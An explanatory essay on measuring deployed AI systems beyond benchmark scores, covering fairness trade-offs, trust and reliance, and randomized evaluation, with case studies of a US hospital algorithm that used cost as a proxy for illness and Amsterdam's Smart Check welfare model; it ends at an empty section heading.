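# Measuring AI systems in use: disparities, trust and decision quality beyond benchmark scores

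## What a model's score measures and what it leaves out

Developers usually report how good an artificial intelligence (AI) system is with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. The result is a score, such as the share of medical exam questions that a chatbot answers correctly. This is a model-level score because it describes the model working alone on inputs chosen beforehand. When a hospital, court or welfare office uses the model, the results also depend on who reads its output, what the organisation does next and whom that affects. A system-level measure describes the model, its users and the surrounding procedure together.

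Most benchmarks are public, so anyone can rerun them, and they give researchers a common way to compare models. The problem is how people interpret the scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the capability itself. For example, they treat a model that does well on mathematics problems as one that can reason mathematically. People deciding whether to deploy the model also have to judge whether that capability would benefit anyone.

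### One application, from form to effect

Suppose a city pays a rent allowance to people whose income has dropped. Some applications contain errors that would lead to a wrong payment, and the city has bought a model to pick these out. Dana, a warehouse worker on variable shifts, applies in March. (Dana and the city are invented.)

Before the model runs, software converts the claimant's form and wage records into figures such as last month's income, rent, household size and earlier claims. Mistakes can enter at this step. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes one that Human Rights Watch reported in Britain's Universal Credit benefit. The system added up income over a rolling one-month window that began with the claim. Wages received on 30 March and 29 April could fall into the same window, so that a person earning £1,000 a month appeared to earn £2,000.

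The model uses Dana's row of figures to compute a score of 0.72, an estimate of the probability that her application contains an error. The software flags every application that scores above 0.6, and this flag is the output.

An official then opens the file and sees the flag. She has about ten minutes to decide whether to pay or hold the payment for a check, and she holds it. Dana gets a letter asking for three months of bank statements, and no money goes out until an investigator has read them, which takes six weeks. Dana could fall behind on her rent as a result. But the investigator could also find a real mistake and spare her a debt that she would later have had to repay to the city.

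To benchmark the model, its developers run it on old applications without giving it the known results, then count how often its flag matches them. This tests only the step from the figures to the flag, before the official opens the file. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call a system's immediate outputs its first-order effects and the longer-term consequences of using it second-order effects. A benchmark can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer. They assign the question of whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work to programme evaluation, which studies a programme in use.

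Evaluators who look beyond the flag itself can measure disparities, trust and decision quality, which are easily confused. Disparities are differences between groups of people, such as how often the city holds the payments of younger and older applicants. Trust is the official's attitude towards the tool, while reliance is what she does with its flags. Decision quality is how often, or at what cost, her decisions match what would have been best for the case. Outcomes are what happens afterwards, such as whether Dana keeps her flat.

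### Whether the test measures what its makers say

A benchmark can also fail to measure the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists faced this problem when they designed tests for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call such a thing a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the construct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters* by separating the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A score is weak evidence about the phenomenon if the task represents it badly or the metric is a bad measure of performance on the task. For example, problems from an exam that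 forbids calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can handle more awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures count what the articles report, and a benchmark may be sound even if its article gives no evidence of validity, but buyers have little other information to judge it by.

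In Dana's city the construct is "an application that would lead to a wrong payment". The developers only have a database column showing that an investigator once recorded an error. That column is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Some investigators may have recorded a missing signature as an error, and applications that nobody checked have no entry (the problem of selective labels, which is most serious in studies of bail). A model could match the column perfectly and still be poor at finding wrong payments. The benchmark would not reveal this, because its correct answers come from the same column.

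Jacobs and Wallach set out several checks. One is reliability, which means that similar inputs at different times should give similar results. A model that rated teachers by their pupils' test scores gave a New York middle-school teacher with 26 years' experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and no plausible change in his teaching explains the jump. Checking reliability by varying the start of the one-month window might have caught the Universal Credit fault. Another check is to compare a new measure with an established one for the same construct, but the two can agree because they share the same errors. Criminal risk scores that all count arrests in place of crimes will tend to agree, even though they all include false arrests and miss crimes that led to no arrest.

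### Counting errors group by group

Suppose the city's investigators fully check 100 applications from people under 30 and 100 from older people, whether or not the model flagged them. Younger applicants change jobs more often, and 50 of their applications contain an error, compared with 20 from the older group. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the base rates. The model flagged the applications as follows.

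| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Error, flagged (true positive) | 40 | 16 |
| Error, not flagged (false negative) | 10 | 4 |
| No error, flagged (false positive) | 10 | 4 |
| No error, not flagged (true negative) | 40 | 76 |
| All applications | 100 | 100 |

The flag is right for 172 of the 200 applications, so a benchmark would report an accuracy of 86%. The same counts also give several other rates, each with a different denominator.

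| Measure | Calculation | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| True positive rate, or detection | flagged with an error ÷ all with an error | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | flagged without an error ÷ all without an error | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
| Precision | flagged with an error ÷ all flagged | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |

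The score behind the flag is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of all applications that receive 0.7 contain an error. It is calibrated across groups if this holds for younger and older applicants separately. Equal precision does not guarantee calibration across groups. In the example, 10 of the 50 unflagged applications from younger applicants contain an error (20%), compared with 4 of the 80 from older applicants (5%).

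By detection and precision the model treats the groups alike. Yet a younger person who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to get a flag as an older person who did the same. A better-meaning developer could not have avoided this while keeping the other two rates equal, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short piece of algebra. Write p for the base rate. In a group of N people the model correctly flags p × N × detection of them. If precision is 80%, every four correct flags come with one false one, and in general the false flags number (1 − precision) ÷ precision for each correct flag. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N people without an error gives

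false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection.

For the younger applicants this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for the older ones it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. Only the first factor differs, and the base rate alone determines it.

Equalizing the false positive rates therefore changes precision or the detection rate. If the city accepted a 20% false positive rate for older applicants and kept the same detection rate, 16 of their 32 flags would be false and precision would drop to 50%. If it instead required a 5% false positive rate for younger applicants and kept precision at 80%, the detection rate could be only 20% under the formula, and 40 of the 50 errors would be missed.

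*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The scores must be calibrated within each group, and average scores must be equal across groups both among people who have the property in question and among those who lack it. Meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the model with human judgement does not avoid the conflict.

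A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, made the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates widely known. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* showed that 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS, replied that precision, the share of defendants with medium or high scores who did reoffend, was about equal for the two groups (63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants in ProPublica's own count). Chouldechova showed that equal precision must bring unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, as they did here (51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants).

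Which rate should be equal is a question about values, and the answer depends largely on what happens after a flag. If a flag delays Dana's rent money, the false positive rate measures how often applicants without errors are harmed needlessly. If the city instead sent every flagged applicant an adviser to help correct the form, a false positive would do little harm, and the main concern would be applicants with errors whom the model missed. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are actually disagreements about values.

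The algebra rules out equality on every measure at once, but a model with higher precision at the same detection rate still produces fewer false flags in both groups. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) supports work on less discriminatory alternatives, which finds that cutting false positives need not increase false negatives. A vendor who cites the impossibility result to defend a particular gap should still explain whether a better model was available.

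### Trust and reliance

All of these rates describe flags, but what happens to applicants depends on the official. The usual way to find out how she regards the tool has been to ask her. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

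People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong.

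Neither a questionnaire nor a simple count of agreement can detect that. In the example of the 200 applications again, an official who holds every flagged payment and pays the rest agrees with the model every time, and 86% of her decisions are right. A colleague who reverses ten flags and follows the model on everything else agrees with it 95% of the time. His accuracy is 91% if all ten flags were false and 81% if all ten were sound. Because his agreement rate is the same in both cases, an evaluator can only tell them apart by knowing whether the advice was right for each application.

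Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments that measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. They kept 22 studies from 729 search results, excluding those that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind. They conclude that trust measures do not show whether reliance is appropriate, and that researchers have not yet agreed on what should replace them. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so they are weak evidence about officials, judges or radiologists who do the task daily.

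### Decisions, outcomes and random assignment

To measure decision quality, the city needs a standard independent of both the model and the officials under study. It might ask a panel to decide each case again with the full bank records. It can then compare the accuracy of three arrangements: officials without the model (human-alone), officials who see the model's flag (human-with-AI), and the flag applied automatically (AI-alone). A benchmark measures only the third. Suppose officials decide 80% of cases correctly alone and 84% with the model, while the model alone decides 86% correctly. The model has helped the officials, but their changes to its flags have, on balance, reduced accuracy.

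Process measures describe how well people did the work, such as whether the letter to Dana gave clear reasons, while outcome measures describe what happened to her. Good work can still lead to a bad outcome. A correct and well-explained decision does her no good if the letter goes to an old address. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that institutions which pursue predictive accuracy without considering how the system will be put into practice may harm the people they mean to help.

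Outcomes also have many causes, so it is hard to tell how much of a change is due to the model. Suppose the city starts using the model in January and wrong payments have fallen by a fifth by June. The city may also have redesigned the form in February or hired more staff. Comparing officials who chose to use the tool with those who declined does not solve the problem, because the willing ones may be more careful, or newer, or have easier files. The city needs to know how the same cases would have gone without the model, which it can never observe directly.

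Random assignment can isolate the effect of showing a model's score. If a lottery decides which applications come with a score, the two sets otherwise differ only by chance, even in things nobody thought to record. Any difference in results larger than chance would explain is then the effect of showing the score. With 100 applications in each set, chance often produces a gap as large as the one between 80% and 86% correct, but with 1,000 in each it rarely does.

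Random assignment can still give misleading results when people make the decisions. An official who sees scores on half her files may learn what the model tends to flag and apply the lesson to the other half, which would shrink the measured effect. Randomly assigning whole offices instead of files avoids this but requires many offices. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) discusses how such design choices change the way judges respond to a tool, which can make an experiment misstate the tool's average effect. Where random assignment is impossible, *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) recommends quasi-experimental methods, which use differences in who gets the tool that arise from a policy change, such as a city introducing its model district by district. Unlike with random assignment, the evaluator must then assume that without the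 model, the early districts would have changed in the same way as the late ones.

### The socio-technical view of evaluation

Researchers studied people and machines together before machine learning existed. Schwartz and colleagues trace the term "socio-technical systems" to Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, who used it in 1951 to describe how industrial workers interact with technology. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, drew on sociological studies of technology to apply the idea to research on fair algorithms. They criticized researchers for drawing the boundary of the system around the model, its inputs and its outputs, and then trying to guarantee fairness inside it, a mistake they named the framing trap. For example, a judge deciding whether to release or detain someone may consult a risk score, but the court makes the decision. If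 judges follow the score only some of the time, or depart from it more readily for some defendants, the court's decisions may be unfair even if the score meets a guarantee of fairness.

Suppose the official in Dana's city clears two of the four false flags on older applicants, because she finds their letters more convincing, and none of the ten on younger applicants. Among applicants without an error, she now holds the payments of 20% of the younger ones and 2.5% of the older ones. The gap has grown from fourfold to eightfold, but an audit of the model would not detect this because the model's flags are the same.

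Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, apply the argument to systems that produce text and images. Such systems have no single intended use, and the same input can yield different outputs, so tests on fixed items predict even less about what will happen in practice. With misinformation, for example, evaluators can check factual accuracy from the model's output, but they need studies with people to learn whether readers believe a false statement, and studies of the wider system to learn how it spreads. Weidinger and colleagues want developers to use the results to improve early testing. If monitoring shows that generated computer code works but that users often misunderstand it, they argue, developers should start testing whether the code is legible. They propose a programme but do not demonstrate it, and their evidence that the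 approach succeeds comes from other fields, such as car and drug safety.

Weidinger and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy, trust and other ethical principles from 257 computing papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% assessed its output, with some overlap. A quarter assessed how users and outputs interact. None of the papers traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model, through to a harm that users experienced.

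## A US health-care algorithm that used cost to stand for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Its predictions were about equally accurate for black and white patients, but hospitals that followed it passed over black patients who were sicker than some of the white patients they selected. This happened because the developers had trained the model to predict a proxy label, the cost of a patient's care, and hospitals read the result as a measure of how ill the patient was. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group.

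### How the score selected patients

The extra care is known as high-risk care management. Patients with complex health needs get dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programme is expensive, so hospitals ration places. Ideally they would choose the patients it would help most, but that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without it. Hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so developers only have to predict need, which is easier.

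No database directly records how much care patients need, but insurance claims record what their care cost, and sicker people cost more on average. Hospitals also run these programmes partly to save money, since some of their contracts with insurers make them bear the financial risk of expensive patients. Using cost was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used models, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

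The model takes a patient's claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It produces a risk score, which is in effect a prediction of the patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolling them.

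Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, insurance claims and health records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at this hospital from 2013 to 2015. They counted each patient once for every year observed, which gave 11,929 patient-years for black patients and 88,080 for white patients. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the results.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

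The researchers first checked the score against the costs it predicts. At the median score, care for black patients later cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups.

They then compared the health of black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so black patients had 26.3% more. At equal scores, black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical research, the team calculated that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6% difference in death rates and the HbA1c gap a 30% difference.

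Spending connects the two findings. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The study did not measure why, but earlier research suggests several reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and doctors may treat black patients differently. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned black patients to a black or a white doctor, and those who saw a black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce these differences in cost.

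To see how this changes who gets a place, suppose Ann, Beth and Carl are candidates for two places. Ann and Carl live near a clinic and see specialists regularly, and their care costs $3,000 a year for each condition. Beth struggles to get time off for appointments, and her care costs $2,000 a year for each condition.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
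|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $12,000 | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| Carl | 3 | $9,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Beth | 4 | $8,000 | 3 | 1 (tied) |

If the hospital ranks by cost, Ann and Carl get the places, even though Beth is as sick as Ann and sicker than Carl. The cost predictions here are perfect, so a more accurate model would not help Beth. She would need six conditions to get Ann's score.

Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem either, because black patients were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the hospital automatically identified, so the hospital picked them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Someone looking only at those shares might have concluded that the score favoured black patients.

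### Measuring need at equal score

The measure of disparity that comes out of this study is the difference in need between groups at equal score:

need gap at score s = average need of black patients with score s − average need of white patients with score s.

At the 97th percentile, the gap was 4.8 − 3.8 = 1.0 chronic condition. This comparison resembles a calibration check, except that it uses need instead of cost, which is what the model predicts.

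*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turns the method into instructions for hospitals and insurers. An auditor first writes down the ideal target, which is what the score should predict given the decision it informs, and the actual target, which is what it does predict. The auditor then sorts patients into bands by score, plots each group's average ideal target in each band, and tests the difference between groups at the decision threshold. Software cannot do the first step because it cannot work out from the data what the hospital wanted the score for.

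The data for this kind of audit are harder to get than those for a benchmark. The auditor needs the scores of all patients, including those the hospital did not select, and a measure of need that is separate from the label. Claims were enough to train the model, but the 2019 team also needed diagnoses and laboratory results from health records, and each patient's race, which many organisations do not record. The *Playbook* suggests estimating race from surname and address, which works better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals. The audit could also go wrong if the programme quickly made its patients healthier, because their later records would understate how ill they had been when the hospital scored them. The 2019 team ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

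Comparing patients' need at equal scores suits a programme with few places, where every place given to a healthier patient is lost to a sicker one. For emergency triage, Obermeyer and colleagues in the *Playbook* put more weight on how often the system caught critical conditions, because missing one can be fatal while a needless first assessment does little harm. The system caught a much larger share of these conditions in white patients than in black patients.

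### What changing the label achieved

The 2019 team ran a simulation to estimate how much the need gap affected selection. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is the study's best-known figure, and it comes from a simulation that used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict. Writers often misdescribe it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes the rise to changing the label from cost to illness. The effect was smaller when the team trained three new models that differed only in their label and tested them on a held-out third of the data. Avoidable cost here means spending on emergency visits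 and hospital stays. The middle three columns show how much of each total belonged to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

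The black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while the models differ by three or four percentage points on the middle columns. A buyer who compared them on the middle columns alone might think the choice hardly mattered.

Doctors decided whether to enroll many of the patients below the automatic threshold, but their review did little to offset the choice of label. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each score band but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the paper's test shows that this difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

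Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. The manufacturer found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build better measures of health into a future version. The 84% comes from rescoring past records, so it does not measure how many patients gained a place or became healthier as a result.

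### Is cost a fair target, and is recorded illness a better one?

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. This reply has some merit. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to predict cost itself. An insurer setting next year's budget is in the second group, and a model that predicted illness would be the wrong tool for that purpose.

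The defence is weaker when the same score is used to decide who gets a nurse. The score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. Even a hospital that cared only about money would have reason to choose a different label, because evidence indicates that these programmes do not lower total spending. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. The savings, if any, are in avoidable costs. A model trained to predict avoidable costs identified more of them than the total-cost model did, and the black share of its top group was 21.0%, compared with 14.1% for the total-cost model.

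However, illness is itself a stand-in for benefit, since some moderately sick patients may gain more from an extra nurse than some very sick ones. The study shows that black patients had to be sicker to get a place, but it does not show how much this harmed their health, because it did not compare how patients fared with and without the programme.

The other objection is that recorded illness, like cost, depends on access to care. A patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. The model's scores understate the true risk for everyone, and most for black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The *Playbook* acknowledges that its own measures have the same problem, including blood pressure, which staff can only take from patients who turn up.

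This objection probably strengthens the central finding. If doctors miss more illness in black patients, the true gap between black and white patients with the same score is larger than one condition. The black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients despite being sicker, which fits that explanation. The objection is a bigger problem for the remedy, because a model retrained on recorded conditions will still overlook undiagnosed people. One organisation that worked with the *Playbook*'s authors tried to address this for diabetes. It trained a model only on patients who had taken a blood sugar test, used the model to score those who had not, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest scores. In early results, the model disproportionately flagged patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

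### What vendors, researchers and regulators did next

On 25 October 2019, the date of the *Science* issue that carried the paper, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth. They told the company to either show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or stop using it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the algorithm had not broken any regulator's rules.

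Researchers took up the idea faster than the law did. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* defines an unbiased algorithm as one where patients with the same score have the same basic needs. In 2022, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* included a question on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The *Playbook* lists other labels with the same weakness, such as missed appointments. Clinics want to predict who will choose not to come, but their records also include people who could not get there.

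*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses the data that the 2019 team released to compare how well simple and complex models trained on cost find patients with at least three chronic diseases. It argues that extra inputs can do harm when the label is a proxy. For example, distance from a clinic might improve a prediction of cost because people who live far away get less care. In 2025 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presented a tool that needed only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased label among total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. That makes an audit easier to run, although someone still has to propose the candidate labels.

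In July 2024 New York told insurers to test the AI systems they use in underwriting and pricing for unfair discrimination and to look for less biased alternatives, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. A federal rule printed in the Federal Register (2024) is closer to this case. It bars discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include tools that determine eligibility for certain care, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination. Impact Pro would come under this duty because it used age and sex. But a hospital that checked only how its tools use race would have found nothing wrong with Impact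 Pro, because the bias came from using cost as the label.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that a court had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity and that its core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). According to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), another HHS rule that year ended the department's use of disparate impact as a test of discrimination under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it, and the cost label caused this kind of harm.

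## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, from fairness tests to live pilot

Amsterdam looked for bias in its Smart Check model before relying on it, whereas American hospitals were already using the health-care score when outside researchers found its bias. The city built Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers corrected it. In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often instead, and the city stopped the project that November.

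Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the case and published their findings in 2025. Data protection law barred the city from giving them individual records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures, though the results were substantively the same.

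### What Smart Check predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since people who are overpaid must repay the excess.

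Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it easier to see how the inputs produce the score. The software flagged any application that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy". According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third decided on the benefit.

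The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The label was a proxy: whether city staff had considered a case worth investigating, which the city admitted was a subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

### The measure the city chose

The city decided to equalize the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so no group should face more than its share of them. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

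| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |

By the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The other three measures point the other way, but by different amounts. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged by the city's measure and 70% more likely by the false positive rate. A short formula connects the two:

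false positive share = share of the group not worth investigating × false positive rate.

The table implies that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. The non-Dutch group therefore had proportionally fewer people whom the model could wrongly flag, which kept its false positive share down. But a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order still faced a much higher risk of being wrongly flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

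The city's choice, the false positive share, is easier to calculate in practice because staff only need to check the flagged applications and count the rest. The false positive rate also requires them to find out which unflagged applications were in order, information that a live system rarely provides.

### How reweighting closed the gap

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

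The city measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which changes how much each past case counts but leaves the labels alone. Suppose the data hold 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, and staff labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as worth investigating. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 50. A standard formula divides the expected number by the actual one:

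| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 | 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 |

After weighting, both groups count as 50 and 50, so the model gains less from inputs that happen to separate the nationalities. Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern. On the test data, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a pilot.

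Other gaps remained or grew. The developers had corrected only for nationality, so men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before. The gap in false discovery rates widened, as expected when base rates are unequal. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference, which the city had not checked for.

Reweighting can also close a gap by making one group worse off. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a medical model that looks for patients with a condition, where the harm is in missing someone. When the condition was more common in a minority group, reweighting brought the two groups' miss rates closer together. About three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more patients in the minority group, and overall accuracy barely changed. In a welfare check, the burden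 falls on the people flagged, so the equivalent risk is that more Western applicants are investigated needlessly.

That would be an injustice if the old labels were accurate, as the simulations assume. If investigators had recorded too many problems among non-Western applicants, giving those cases less weight would partly undo the error, but the city had no independent record to check this against. The city did have an early warning about the method. A researcher compared fairness formulas there in 2020 and concluded that they do not always deliver what they promise, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office, CBS.

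### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the city's register entry. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had. The share of flags that turned out to be justified barely changed.

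Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found a higher risk for applicants with children.

Accounts differ on how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so a direct comparison was no longer possible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could only compare the pilot with caseworkers' results on earlier applicants, which is weaker evidence because the two groups of applicants may have differed.

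The model may have flagged too many people because half the cases in its training data were worth investigating, which tends to make scores too high for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold above 0.56 could have fixed that. The change in who was wrongly flagged is harder to explain.

### Why a closed gap can reopen

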